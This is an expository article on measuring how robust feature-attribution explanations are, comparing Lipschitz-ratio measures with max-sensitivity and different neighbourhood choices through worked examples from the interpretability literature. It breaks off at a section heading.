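# Measuring the robustness of model explanations with Lipschitz continuity

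## Attributions, attacks on them, and the Lipschitz condition

A neural network computes a prediction from its input through so many arithmetic steps that nobody can tell from them why the network made that prediction. An attribution is one attempt to explain a single prediction by scoring how much each input feature contributed to it. Researchers have known since 2017 that changing the input too slightly for a person to notice can rearrange these scores while the prediction stays the same. An attribution method is robust to the extent that this does not happen. One family of definitions measures robustness by dividing the change in the attribution by the size of the change in the input, an idea that comes from the Lipschitz condition in calculus.

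### What an attribution is

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a model that predicts flu from a patient's record. The attribution for one patient gives positive scores to sneezing and headache, and a negative score to the absence of fatigue, which is evidence against flu. With invented numbers, the scores might be +0.5 for sneezing, +0.3 for headache and −0.2 for no fatigue. A doctor can compare these scores with what she knows about flu and decide whether to trust the prediction. The features are words when the input is a text and pixels when it is a photograph. People usually view pixel scores as a heat map.

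Five attribution methods appear often in work on robustness. The simplest is the plain gradient, also called saliency. In a linear model, the size of a feature's weight shows its importance. Close to any one image, a linear function approximates a deep network, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the absolute value of each derivative as the score, which needs only one backward pass through the network.

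A derivative describes only the immediate surroundings of the input, and that causes trouble where the model's output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero. This function equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 from there on. At x = 2 its gradient is 0, although x is the only thing that could have raised the output. Their own method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a neutral baseline input x′ (for images, often a black one), moves in a straight line to the actual input and accumulates the gradients on the way:

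IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The scores then add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In the example, with the baseline at 0, the feature x receives the full score of 1.

In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) address a different defect, the speckled look of gradient maps. They add different random noise to each of several copies of an image, compute a gradient map for each copy and average the maps. They saw little improvement beyond 50 copies, judging by eye because nobody has the correct map to compare with.

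LIME, introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues, needs no access to the model's internals. It removes random subsets of the words (or greys out patches of an image) and records the model's prediction for each altered copy. It then fits a linear model with few non-zero weights to these predictions, counting copies closer to the original more heavily, and uses the fitted weights as the scores.

SHAP applies the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) defines the method as starting from the average prediction, revealing the features one at a time, and crediting each with the resulting change in the expected prediction. These changes can depend on the order in which features are revealed, so SHAP averages them over all orders.

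These methods can give different scores for the same input without any of them being wrong. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the example of the model f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). Integrated Gradients gives the scores (½, ½) with the baseline (0, 0) and (0, 1) with the baseline (1, 0), while the plain gradient is (1, 1). Measuring how a change in the input affects the scores therefore requires keeping the method and its settings fixed.

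### Attacks on explanations

In an attack on an explanation, someone alters the input slightly so that the predicted class stays the same and the attribution changes as much as possible. The idea goes back to Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, who wrote it as an optimisation problem. For an image x with attribution I(x), find the alteration δ that solves

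maximise D(I(x), I(x + δ)), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and the same predicted class for x and x + δ.

Here D measures how much the two attributions differ, and the condition on δ means that no pixel may change by more than ε. The search takes 300 small steps from the original image, each in a direction that increases D, and moves any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to the limit. It returns the image with the largest D among those it visited that still have the original class.

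The attack has several versions. One lowers the scores of the most important pixels, another shifts the heat map's centre of mass as far as possible, and a targeted version moves the scores into a region the attacker chooses. On a photograph of a trailer truck, the targeted version moved the heat map to a cloud above the truck, but the network still classified the picture as a trailer truck.

For the main test, Ghorbani and colleagues used the SqueezeNet network and 512 correctly classified photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection. They attacked plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which passes contributions backwards through the network layer by layer. As a control, they moved every pixel up or down at random by ε. With ε = 8, on a pixel scale from 0 to 255, this random noise alone reduced the average overlap between the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels before and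 after to less than 30% for all three methods. The deliberate attacks changed the attributions far more, and Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three to attack.

The random-noise figure probably overstates the problem. In the same experiments, noise did not substantially change the overall shape of the heat maps. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023) also object, in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, that counting shared top pixels penalises a shift of one or two pixels too heavily. This objection is weaker for the attack on the centre of mass, which produced the most visible changes.

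Attributions for text can be attacked in the same way. *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (2022) formulates the attack on sentences as a search for the largest change in the attribution near the original input. In *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022) replaced "press" with "hit" in "press the delete key". The classifier's prediction stayed the same and its confidence fell from 0.99 to 0.95, but the correlation between the old and new word scores was −0.05. A correlation over so few words is a crude measure, but a reader would hardly guess from the two explanations that the sentences are nearly the same.

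This is a problem only for people who act on the explanation. Ghorbani and colleagues imagine that a model classifies a pathology image as malignant and a doctor uses the attribution to decide where to take a biopsy. A second image that looks identical to her and is also classified as malignant could lead her to biopsy a different place. If an attacker made the second image, the attacker would have chosen that place.

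The older and better-known kind of attack makes the network misclassify an image that looks unchanged. Comparing predictions with correct labels exposes these errors, but it can't detect an attack on the explanation, which keeps the predicted label the same. Protection against one kind of attack may not protect against the other. In a very simple network, a weighted sum followed by one non-linear function, the same alteration disturbs both the prediction and the gradient. For deeper networks, Ghorbani and colleagues used 1,000 small photographs to measure the angle between the direction that most disturbs the attribution and the direction that most disturbs the prediction. They concluded that the two directions can be orthogonal.

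They do not hold the attribution methods responsible. A plain gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both the original input and the attacked one, but the network behaves differently at the two points. Networks built from ReLU units are roughly piecewise linear, so the gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at the boundaries. Smilkov and colleagues plotted this along a short path between two images that look the same to a person. The network classified every image on the path correctly, yet the derivatives for a single pixel varied widely, even though the path's direction was random rather than adversarial. A measurement of robustness therefore describes an attribution method on a particular model, and the same method may do well on one model and badly on another.

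### The Lipschitz condition

An ordinary function f satisfies the Lipschitz condition if there is a number L such that, for every pair of inputs x and y,

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · |x − y|.

A function is Lipschitz continuous if there is a number L such that the output changes by at most L times the change in the input. The smallest such L is the function's Lipschitz constant. For f(x) = 3x, the difference between two outputs is always three times the difference between the inputs, so its Lipschitz constant is 3.

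A step function that equals 0 below x = 1 and 1 from there on fails the condition. Two inputs 0.1 apart, one on each side of the step, have outputs that differ by 1, a ratio of 10. If the inputs are 0.001 apart, the ratio is 1,000. It grows without limit as the inputs approach the step, so no finite L exists. A continuous function can also fail the condition. The square root rises from 0 to √h between 0 and h, a ratio of 1/√h, which grows without limit as h shrinks toward 0.

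When inputs and outputs are lists of numbers, a measure of length ‖·‖ replaces the absolute value. For robustness of explanations the function to put into the inequality is the map φ that takes an input to its attribution. The model itself does not appear in it directly:

‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖.

*On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) applied the condition this way, but only to pairs of nearby inputs. The left side of the condition is the attribution distance, and ‖x − y‖ is the input distance. The Lipschitz ratio of a pair is its attribution distance divided by its input distance, and a high ratio means low robustness.

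A model and its attribution can have very different Lipschitz constants. The model f(x) = 3x has the constant L = 3, but its gradient is 3 everywhere, so its plain-gradient attribution never changes and has the constant 0. The levelling-off function of Sundararajan and colleagues has L = 1, but its gradient jumps from 1 to 0 at x = 1, so its plain-gradient attribution has no finite constant.

Changing the attribution method fixes this. With a baseline of 0, the Integrated Gradients score equals f(x) by completeness, and its Lipschitz constant is 1. SmoothGrad, averaged over very many noisy copies of the input, turns the step into a smooth ramp whose steepest slope is 1/(σ√(2π)), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. For σ = 0.1, that slope is about 4.

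Real networks can also give nearly identical predictions but very different explanations for similar inputs. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched for the alteration of one dog photograph that gave the highest Lipschitz ratio for a ResNet, a large image classifier. The network classified both versions as "bull mastiff", with probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307, but the saliency maps were strikingly different. Any check of the model's own stability would have found no problem with this pair. The example is only an illustration, because the search required too much computation to run on more than a few images of this size. On a two-dimensional toy dataset, they found that LIME and SHAP gave stable scores for a linear classifier, but scores that varied considerably between neighbouring points for a small neural network. Sarpong and Commey list the Lipschitz condition among the formal properties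 proposed for attributions and note that plain gradients do not satisfy it in practice.

### Why similar inputs should have similar explanations

The demand that attributions be stable rests on an assumption about explanations, not on mathematics. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) looked at how researchers test whether an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning, a quality called fidelity or faithfulness. They found that many of the tests rely on what they call the Prediction Assumption: on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. An attribution represents the reasoning, so the same constraint should apply to it. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives clearly different explanations for two nearly identical inputs that the model treats alike. The attack on image explanations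 is designed to produce such cases. The limit on how much each pixel can change keeps the inputs similar, and the condition on the predicted class is meant to keep the decisions similar.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that explanations should be robust because of how people use them. Readers take an explanation to hold for the input and its surroundings, which it can do only if it stays roughly constant there. Some readers also want to use the explanation as a simplified model to predict what would happen if the input were a little different, which again requires that small changes to the input not change the explanation much.

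The assumption is more useful for refuting a method's faithfulness than for confirming it. One pair of similar inputs with the same prediction and conflicting attributions counts against a method, but proving faithfulness would require checking a very large number of pairs, perhaps the whole input space. A method that returned the same scores for every input would also pass every such test. Jacovi and Goldberg presented the assumption as one the field already relied on and left its merits for others to debate. Others have since debated them, mainly over models that are themselves unstable.

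They also doubt that verdicts of "faithful" or "unfaithful" are very useful. An explanation simplifies the model, so it must be wrong somewhere, and a determined critic will find the error. They ask instead for a measure of how faithful an explanation is. A Lipschitz constant is at least a measure of degree, since it bounds how much the attribution can change for a given change in the input.

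## Whether to divide by the size of the alteration

A measure of robustness has to account for the size of the alteration, since an explanation ought to change when the input turns into a different one. The Lipschitz ratio divides the attribution distance by the input distance. The alternative is to limit the input distance and record the largest attribution distance among the altered inputs within that limit. This measure is unweighted, meaning that it treats an alteration at the limit the same as one a hundred times smaller. Researchers use both approaches, and the two can rank the same attribution methods differently.

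### Measures that only set a limit

The standard unweighted measure is max-sensitivity, which comes from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*. For an attribution method φ, an input x and a radius r, it is

SENS_MAX(φ, x, r) = max ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖, over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r.

Suppose only three altered inputs lie within a radius of 0.10. They are at distances 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10, and they move the attribution by 0.10, 0.40 and 0.30 respectively. Max-sensitivity is then 0.40, and it would still be 0.40 if the largest movement had occurred at distance 0.01.

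Yeh and colleagues present max-sensitivity as closely related to the local Lipschitz constant, which is the largest Lipschitz ratio between x and any input within the radius. They leave out the division because the local Lipschitz constant of a plain gradient can be infinite in a network of ReLU units. Max-sensitivity is finite as long as the scores themselves have an upper limit, which makes it easier to estimate by random sampling. They call both quantities "sensitivity", so readers can't tell from the name alone whether a published figure involves division.

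They used the measure to test whether smoothing makes attributions more stable. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, averaging over noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does, lowered the max-sensitivity of the plain gradient from 0.86 to 0.23 and that of Integrated Gradients from 0.77 to 0.22. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, smoothing left the max-sensitivity of a version of the gradient multiplied by the input at 1.15. The undivided form is still in use. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for models that process documents, estimates max-sensitivity by adding random noise between −r and r to the input. It also reports average sensitivity, which replaces the maximum with the mean over the sampled alterations.

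Dividing by the size of the alteration makes no difference for a method that returns the same scores for every input, because its max-sensitivity and local Lipschitz constant are both 0. Yeh and colleagues measure fidelity as well as max-sensitivity.

For text, linguistic rules can replace the radius. *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* defines robustness as 1 minus the largest attribution distance between the original text and any allowed alteration that keeps the predicted class. An allowed alteration replaces words only with near-synonyms of the same part of speech, up to a fixed share of the words. The attribution distance is (1 − PCC)/2, where PCC is the Pearson correlation between the two texts' word scores. It is 0 for perfectly correlated scores, 0.5 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for perfectly negatively correlated ones.

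These rules allow alterations that a reader would notice at once. In one published example, "pitch rumsfeld on base location" in a news item about Romanians becomes "pitch clinton on base places". The correlation between the word scores is −0.07, which makes the attribution distance 0.535 and the robustness 0.465. An alteration that nobody could spot would have the same robustness if it changed the scores equally. The paper reports how similar the texts are in meaning, but does not include this in the robustness score.

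Sinha, Chen and colleagues (2021) set a stricter limit in *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing*. Their attack also has to keep the sentence's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, close to the original. The rank correlation between the old and new word scores fell by over 20% when the attack had changed fewer than 10% of the words on average. They stopped at half the words because a sentence starts to lose its meaning beyond that point. A cut-off like this counts an alteration of 49% of the words in full and ignores one of 51%.

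Another group of tests avoids the question of size by using alterations that should make no difference whatever. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, consider models whose prediction stays exactly the same under a set of transformations. One example is a network that looks for abnormal heartbeats in an electrocardiogram and gives the same answer if the signal shifts in time, with the end wrapping round to the beginning. An explanation that lists the most influential training examples should then stay the same, a property called invariance. A heat map over the signal should shift along with the signal, which is called equivariance. For a set G of transformations g, the equivariance score is

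Equiv(φ, x) = (1/|G|) · Σ s(φ(g·x), g·φ(x)),

where s is the cosine similarity and the sum runs over all g in G. A perfect method scores 1. The invariance score has φ(x) in place of g·φ(x).

The formula does not include the distance between inputs, and the usual Euclidean distance would be useless for transformations such as shifts. If a signal is 0 everywhere except for a single spike of height 1, shifting it by one step or by 50 steps puts it at the same distance from the original, √2. Large shifts also need no allowance, because the correct result is known exactly and any score below 1 is a fault. Max-sensitivity would be misleading here because it would count a heat map that correctly followed the spike as a large change.

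Several methods failed the test. Gradient SHAP, a gradient-based variant of SHAP, compares the input with a random baseline, which need not shift with the input. When a picture of a T-shirt was shifted, the model gave exactly the same probability, but Gradient SHAP's heat map changed. However, when Crabbé and van der Schaar used networks that were only almost invariant, the equivariance of the attributions dropped sharply, and a low score with such a network does not prove that the attribution method is at fault. The test also doesn't cover alterations such as replacing a word or adding a little noise to a photograph, and for these somebody has to decide how much the size of the alteration matters.

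### Dividing by the input distance

Ivankay and colleagues criticised the text measures of 2021, including one from largely the same group of researchers, for ignoring how noticeable the alteration was. In their view a method deserves a better score if only large alterations disturb its explanations. For a text s they define

k(s) = max d[A(s̃), A(s)] / d_s(s̃, s), over all s̃ in N(s) with the same predicted class as s.

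Here A(s) is the attribution for the text s, and d is the same attribution distance as before, (1 − PCC)/2. The input distance d_s measures how far the altered text s̃ is from s. The neighbourhood N(s) contains the texts whose input distance from s is below a small number ε, so the definition still has a limit and adds the division to it. The robustness of a method A on a model F is the average over the texts in a dataset S:

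k(A, F) = E[k(s)], for s in S.

Ivankay and colleagues mainly measure input distance with a sentence encoder, a network that computes embeddings, but they also try other measures, such as the loss of fluency. In their printed examples, the input distance is 1 − SemS, where SemS is the semantic similarity of the two texts.

| Original text | Alteration | PCC | Attribution distance | SemS | Input distance | Ratio | Reported k |
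|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "intel" news item | newer attack | 0.27 | 0.365 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 18.3 | 20 |
| "intel" news item | older attack | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 4.0 | 4 |
| "press the delete key" | "hit" | −0.05 | 0.525 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 26.3 | 30 |
| "press the delete key" | "newspaper" | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

The first text is a news item about wi-fi chips, in which two different attacks replaced the same four words. The newer attack turned "introduce a chip" into "launch a specification", which reads naturally. The older one produced "insert a dies that summing support", which any reader would notice. The word scores changed almost equally, by 0.365 and 0.36, so an unweighted measure gives nearly the same result for both alterations. Dividing the change in scores by the size of the alteration gives a ratio more than four times higher for the alteration that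 is hard to notice.

The example "Press the delete key" is weaker evidence for dividing. Replacing "press" with "hit" changed the scores 2.6 times as much as replacing it with "newspaper" did, so the attribution distance alone already puts the two in the right order. Dividing increases that factor to 26.

Rounding accounts for the differences between the calculated ratios and the reported k. A similarity printed as 0.98 can be anything from 0.975 to 0.985, so the input distance is between 0.015 and 0.025. The ratio for the "intel" text can therefore be anywhere from 14.6 to 24.3, which includes the reported 20. For "newspaper", the reported 1.1 corresponds to a similarity of about 0.82, printed as 0.8. Rounding also makes the ratio least precise for subtle alterations, which are the ones it is meant to detect. For the "intel" text, an error of 0.005 in the similarity can change the ratio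 by up to a third for the subtle alteration, but only by about 6% for the gross one.

The scale of k also depends partly on convention. The formal definition of the input distance is (1 − cosine similarity)/2. If SemS is the plain cosine similarity, that formula would double every ratio in the table, but the reported values are not doubled. Either SemS already includes the rescaling or the examples leave it out. The ranking is the same in both cases, but a k of 20 under one convention is 40 under the other.

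Each k in the table is for one altered text, while k(s) is the maximum over all altered texts. For the "intel" text, k(s) is therefore at least 20, and the older attack's clumsy version does not affect it. If the clumsy version were the only way to disturb the explanation, k(s) would fall to 4, but the largest attribution distance would barely change, from 0.365 to 0.36. Dividing therefore affects which alteration determines the result.

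Ivankay and colleagues also compared the two attacks over whole datasets, where the need to divide is less clear. The newer attack changed the attributions more and kept the texts at least as similar to the originals, so it is the stronger attack by any sensible measure. Dividing affects the ranking only when each attack does better on one of the two distances, or when the attacks are nearly tied on one of them, as in the "intel" example.

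### A fixed exchange rate

This example compares three invented attribution methods on the same input, within a radius of 0.10. Method A's attribution changes by 0.40 when the input distance reaches 0.01, then stays constant. Method B's attribution stays constant until the distance reaches 0.10, then changes by 0.40. Method C's attribution changes by 0.02 at a distance of 0.0005, then stays constant.

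Max-sensitivity is 0.40 for both A and B, although an alteration ten times smaller is enough to disturb A. The local Lipschitz constant separates them, with 0.40/0.01 = 40 for A and 0.40/0.10 = 4 for B. Ivankay and colleagues wanted this distinction. But C has a constant of 0.02/0.0005 = 40, the same as A. If the attribution distance is (1 − PCC)/2, the old and new scores have a correlation of 0.20 for A and 0.96 for C. Hardly anyone would draw a different conclusion from C's explanation after the alteration, but C is no more robust than A by this ratio. Such ties matter because the numbers have little meaning on their own. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola write that no single value of the ratio is ideal, and they use it only to compare methods.

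If we divide the change in the attribution by the size of the alteration, only the ratio between them affects the score. C's attribution moves one-twentieth as far as A's, but the alteration to C's input is also one-twentieth the size, so A and C get the same score.

When the attribution varies smoothly with the input, there is a good argument for dividing by the size of the alteration. For small alterations, halving the alteration roughly halves the change in the attribution, so the ratio stays about the same. One number then describes the area around the input and hardly depends on the radius the researcher chose. Max-sensitivity, by contrast, would roughly double if the researcher doubled the radius. The argument does not apply where the attribution jumps, as it does for all three invented methods.

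The rate also has to make sense for the people who read the explanations. If nobody can notice an alteration at distance 0.01, one at 0.0005 is no more deceptive, so C's high constant reflects a degree of subtlety that makes no difference to readers. A possible repair is to divide by 0.01 whenever the input distance is smaller than that. This gives 40 for A, 4 for B and 2 for C, which is a plausible order. However, setting the threshold would require finding out what readers notice, and the fixed rate would still apply above it.

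An attribution distance based on correlation cannot exceed 1, so dividing by the input distance limits the ratio to 5 when the input distance is 0.20, as in the "newspaper" example, and to 50 when it is 0.02. The maximum in k(s) therefore tends to come from very subtle alterations. This is partly the purpose of the definition, but it also makes cases like C more likely to determine the result.

Max-sensitivity and the local Lipschitz constant are not independent of each other. If L(r) is the local Lipschitz constant within radius r, then, as Yeh and colleagues note,

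SENS_MAX(r) ≤ r · L(r).

For any altered input within the radius, the attribution distance equals the Lipschitz ratio times the input distance. The ratio is at most L(r) and the input distance is at most r, so the attribution distance is at most r · L(r). For B this limit is 0.10 × 4 = 0.40, which equals its max-sensitivity. For A and C it is 0.10 × 40 = 4, which is ten times the max-sensitivity of A and 200 times that of C. The attribution distance cannot exceed 1, so an upper limit of 4 is uninformative.

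A low local Lipschitz constant thus guarantees a low max-sensitivity. Sarpong and Commey likewise write that an attribution satisfying the Lipschitz condition has a bounded max-sensitivity at every radius. The converse does not hold, since C has a max-sensitivity of only 0.02 but a constant of 40.

### Measuring at many radii

Someone who prefers unweighted measures can reply that max-sensitivity can be measured at several radii. The resulting curves separate the three methods without dividing by the size of the alteration. The table shows three points on each method's curve, together with the local Lipschitz constant within 0.10. It also includes a fourth invented method, D, whose attribution moves by 0.02 at a distance of 0.0005, like C's, and by 0.40 at 0.10, like B's.

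| Method | Max-sensitivity at r = 0.0005 | at r = 0.01 | at r = 0.10 | Local Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 40 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 4 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 40 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 40 |

The reply is correct, and the local Lipschitz constant can be computed from the full curve. It is the largest value, over all radii, of the curve's height divided by the radius. By the inequality, this quotient never exceeds the constant. It reaches the constant at the distance where the Lipschitz ratio is highest, because the curve there is at least as high as the attribution distance found at that distance. The curve can't be reconstructed from the constant alone.

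A simpler compromise is to report two numbers. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which evaluates explanations for classifiers of remote-sensing images, uses both average sensitivity and an estimate of the local Lipschitz constant. Max-sensitivity and the local Lipschitz constant together would separate A, B and C, but not A from D, because both have a max-sensitivity of 0.40 and a constant of 40. Only the curve shows that an alteration of 0.01 completely changes A's explanation and hardly affects D's.

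Sinha and colleagues give an example of such a curve from real data. They attacked the explanation of a negative review, "a sometimes tedious film", and recorded how far the centre of mass of the word scores moved. Replacing "tedious" with "exasperating" moved it by 0.82. A second replacement brought the total to 0.92 and a third to 0.95, while the model's confidence fell from 0.98 to 0.57. A single maximum over all three steps would be 0.95, which doesn't show that the first replacement caused most of the movement. Dividing by the number of replaced words gives 0.82, 0.46 and 0.32, so the ratio is highest for the first replacement, but it doesn't show how little the next two added.

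*Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* plots the correlation between old and new word scores against the share of words replaced, up to 40%, and summarises each plot by the area under the curve. The two versions of the "intel" text would fall on almost the same point, since both attacks replaced the same four words and the correlations were 0.27 and 0.28. "Hit" and "newspaper" each replace one word, so they would also share a position on the horizontal axis. The curve can separate subtle from gross alterations only if that axis shows an input distance that reflects what readers notice. Dividing by the size of the alteration requires the same kind of distance.

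Ivankay and colleagues also avoided relying on a single number by plotting k against the share of words replaced and comparing the areas under the curves. For most models and datasets, the newer attack's area was larger than the older attack's by 30 to 50% when the input distance came from sentence embeddings, and by 50 to 150% when it was the loss of fluency. The size of the advantage depends heavily on which input distance is in the denominator.

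One disadvantage of curves is that they can cross. A's curve is never below B's, so A is less robust than B regardless of how much weight one gives to the size of the alteration. But C's curve is higher than A's for radii from 0.0005 up to 0.01, and A's is higher from there on, so ranking A and C requires deciding how much the smallest alterations matter. The ratio and max-sensitivity build in different answers, and a reader who sees only the final number may not realise that there was a decision to make.

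A researcher still needs a single number for some purposes, such as training a model to have more robust explanations or choosing one worst alteration to show to a reader. But she does not have to choose a measure before running the experiment. If she stores both distances for every altered input, she can calculate the ratio, max-sensitivity and the curve afterwards. The curve will be less reliable at radii where she tried few alterations.

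## Which inputs to compare

Max-sensitivity and the local Lipschitz constant are both maxima over pairs of inputs. For the same model and attribution method, one choice of pairs can give a Lipschitz constant of 0 and another an infinite one. A published value therefore means little without a description of the neighbourhood, which is the set of altered inputs that the researcher compared with the original.

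### Global and local definitions

The global form of the Lipschitz condition covers every pair of inputs. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola reject it for explanations, because there is no reason to expect very distant inputs to have the same explanation. A model might judge a student's loan application by her income and a company director's by his debts, and both attributions could be right. Their own definition is local. An attribution method φ is locally Lipschitz if for every input x₀ there are numbers δ > 0 and L such that

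‖x − x₀‖ < δ implies ‖φ(x) − φ(x₀)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x₀‖.

Both δ and L can differ from one x₀ to the next.

The argument from distant inputs is weaker than it looks, because the global condition permits a larger difference in attributions as the distance between inputs grows. Distant pairs also don't raise the constant if every point on the straight line between them is a valid input. If we cut that line into short steps, the attribution distance between its ends is at most the sum of the attribution distances over the steps, so the ratio for the whole line can't exceed the highest ratio for a single step.

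A global Lipschitz constant is one number for the whole input space, so it can't show where the explanation is steady and where it isn't. The model f(x) = x³ has the gradient 3x², and the Lipschitz ratio for two inputs x and y is 3|x + y|. This has no upper limit, so no global constant exists. But if x₀ is compared only with inputs within 0.1 of it, the largest ratio is 0.3 for x₀ = 0, 6.3 for x₀ = 1 and 60.3 for x₀ = 10. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) also objects to a uniform bound, because real data often occupy an irregularly shaped, low-dimensional part of the input space, and a single bound for all of it may be too restrictive.

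Global constants are still useful for guarantees, because a limit that holds for all pairs also holds for all nearby pairs. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves such a limit for SmoothGrad and for a variant of LIME. The paper's informal description requires similar explanations only for nearby points with similar labels, but its formal definition covers all pairs, regardless of label.

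### One input or every pair nearby

To turn the local definition into a measurement, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola fix a radius ε and estimate the local Lipschitz constant within it:

L̂(x₀) = max ‖φ(x₀) − φ(x)‖ / ‖x₀ − x‖, over all x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε.

Every pair includes x₀. This suits a reader who wants to know how easily a particular explanation could have been different. The alternative is to take the highest ratio among all pairs inside the ball of radius ε, including pairs without x₀. For a differentiable attribution, this equals the steepest slope anywhere in the ball, which Yeh and colleagues list as a separate measure. The two results are usually close when the attribution is smooth. For the gradient of f(x) = x³ within 0.1 of x₀ = 1, they are 6.3 and 6.6.

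They can be very far apart when the attribution jumps. The simplest case is a single ReLU unit, f(x) = max(0, x), with the gradient as its attribution. The gradient is 0 for negative x, 1 for positive x, and by convention 0 at the kink, x = 0. Suppose the input is −a, just below the kink, and the radius is 0.2. Moving the input just past zero changes the attribution by 1 over a distance barely greater than a, so the ratio can get arbitrarily close to 1/a.

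| Input | Local Lipschitz constant | Highest ratio among all pairs in the ball | Max-sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 10 | infinite | 1 |
| −0.001 | 1,000 | infinite | 1 |

The all-pairs value is infinite because the ball contains pairs of inputs that lie on opposite sides of zero and are as close together as we like. The value is infinite for any ball that contains a jump, no matter how small the jump is or how far it is from the input being explained.

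The formal definition requires only that some δ exist. For the input −0.001 in this example, we can choose δ = 0.0005, and then L = 0 because the gradient is constant within that distance. The gradient of a ReLU unit is therefore locally Lipschitz, with L = 0, at every point except the kink at zero. The constant of 1,000 appears only when the researcher fixes a radius that reaches past zero.

Yeh and colleagues prefer max-sensitivity because of jumps like this one. With x₀ fixed, the local Lipschitz constant is infinite only if x₀ lies exactly on a kink, which rarely happens. But it grows without limit as x₀ approaches one, and random sampling estimates it poorly. Around −0.001, about half of all random changes within 0.2 cross the kink, so a few samples are enough to find the max-sensitivity of 1. Only about one in 3,600 changes gives a ratio above 900.

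One can reply that a robustness measure should expose explanations that flip under a tiny step. For the input −0.001, an imperceptible step changes the explanation from "x has no influence" to "x has full influence". For −0.1, the step must be 100 times longer, but max-sensitivity doesn't reflect this difference. Meanwhile, the model's output hardly changes, from 0 at −0.001 to 0.001 at +0.001.

This reply is convincing for a fixed input, with two reservations. First, the gradient is correct on both sides of the kink, so the constant of 1,000 reflects where the input lies and isn't evidence of an error in the attribution method. Second, the constant doesn't distinguish this flip from a trivial one, just as it didn't separate the invented methods A and C, so it should be reported with the attribution distance of the worst pair. The reply doesn't justify comparing all pairs, which gives infinity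 for both inputs and so doesn't distinguish them. That comparison makes sense only for attributions without jumps, such as SmoothGrad's.

### Altered inputs or real examples

A ball of radius ε contains every possible input within that distance, including many that would never occur. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also define a version that uses only real examples. For a sample X, such as the test set, it is

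L̃(xᵢ) = max ‖φ(xᵢ) − φ(xⱼ)‖ / ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖, over all other xⱼ in X with ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ ≤ ε.

They used it for COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants with scores for their risk of reoffending. Its variables are categories, so a value a tenth of the way from one category to another doesn't correspond to a possible defendant. They also recommend it when real data hardly vary in some directions, because changing an input in such a direction makes it unrealistic. The calculation is simple, since it only compares a finite number of examples.

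They call this version weaker, and in the ReLU example it can miss the problem. If the only examples within 0.2 of −0.001 are −0.05 and −0.12, all three attributions are 0, so the result is 0. If the sample also contains +0.05, the result is 1/0.051, or about 20, still far below 1,000. A low value may mean that the explanation is stable or that the sample is sparse, so the number of neighbours belongs in the report too.

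Categorical data cause two further problems. If a researcher codes a category as 0 or 1 without rescaling it, two people who differ in that category are at least 1 apart, so a radius of 0.1 excludes the pair. Two people with identical records are at distance 0, where the ratio is undefined. This doesn't matter if their attributions are also identical, but LIME samples randomly and can give the same record different scores on two runs.

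A third way to obtain neighbours is to add random noise to the input. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) notes that Gaussian noise removes the need to set ε. The researcher still has to choose the standard deviation of the noise, which determines how far most neighbours lie from the input.

The right neighbourhood depends on the purpose of the test. An attacker can submit any input the system accepts, so a test against attacks should search the whole ball around the input, or all permitted combinations of values if the data are categorical. A court that wants to know whether similar defendants receive similar explanations should compare real defendants.

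### Whether the predicted class must stay the same

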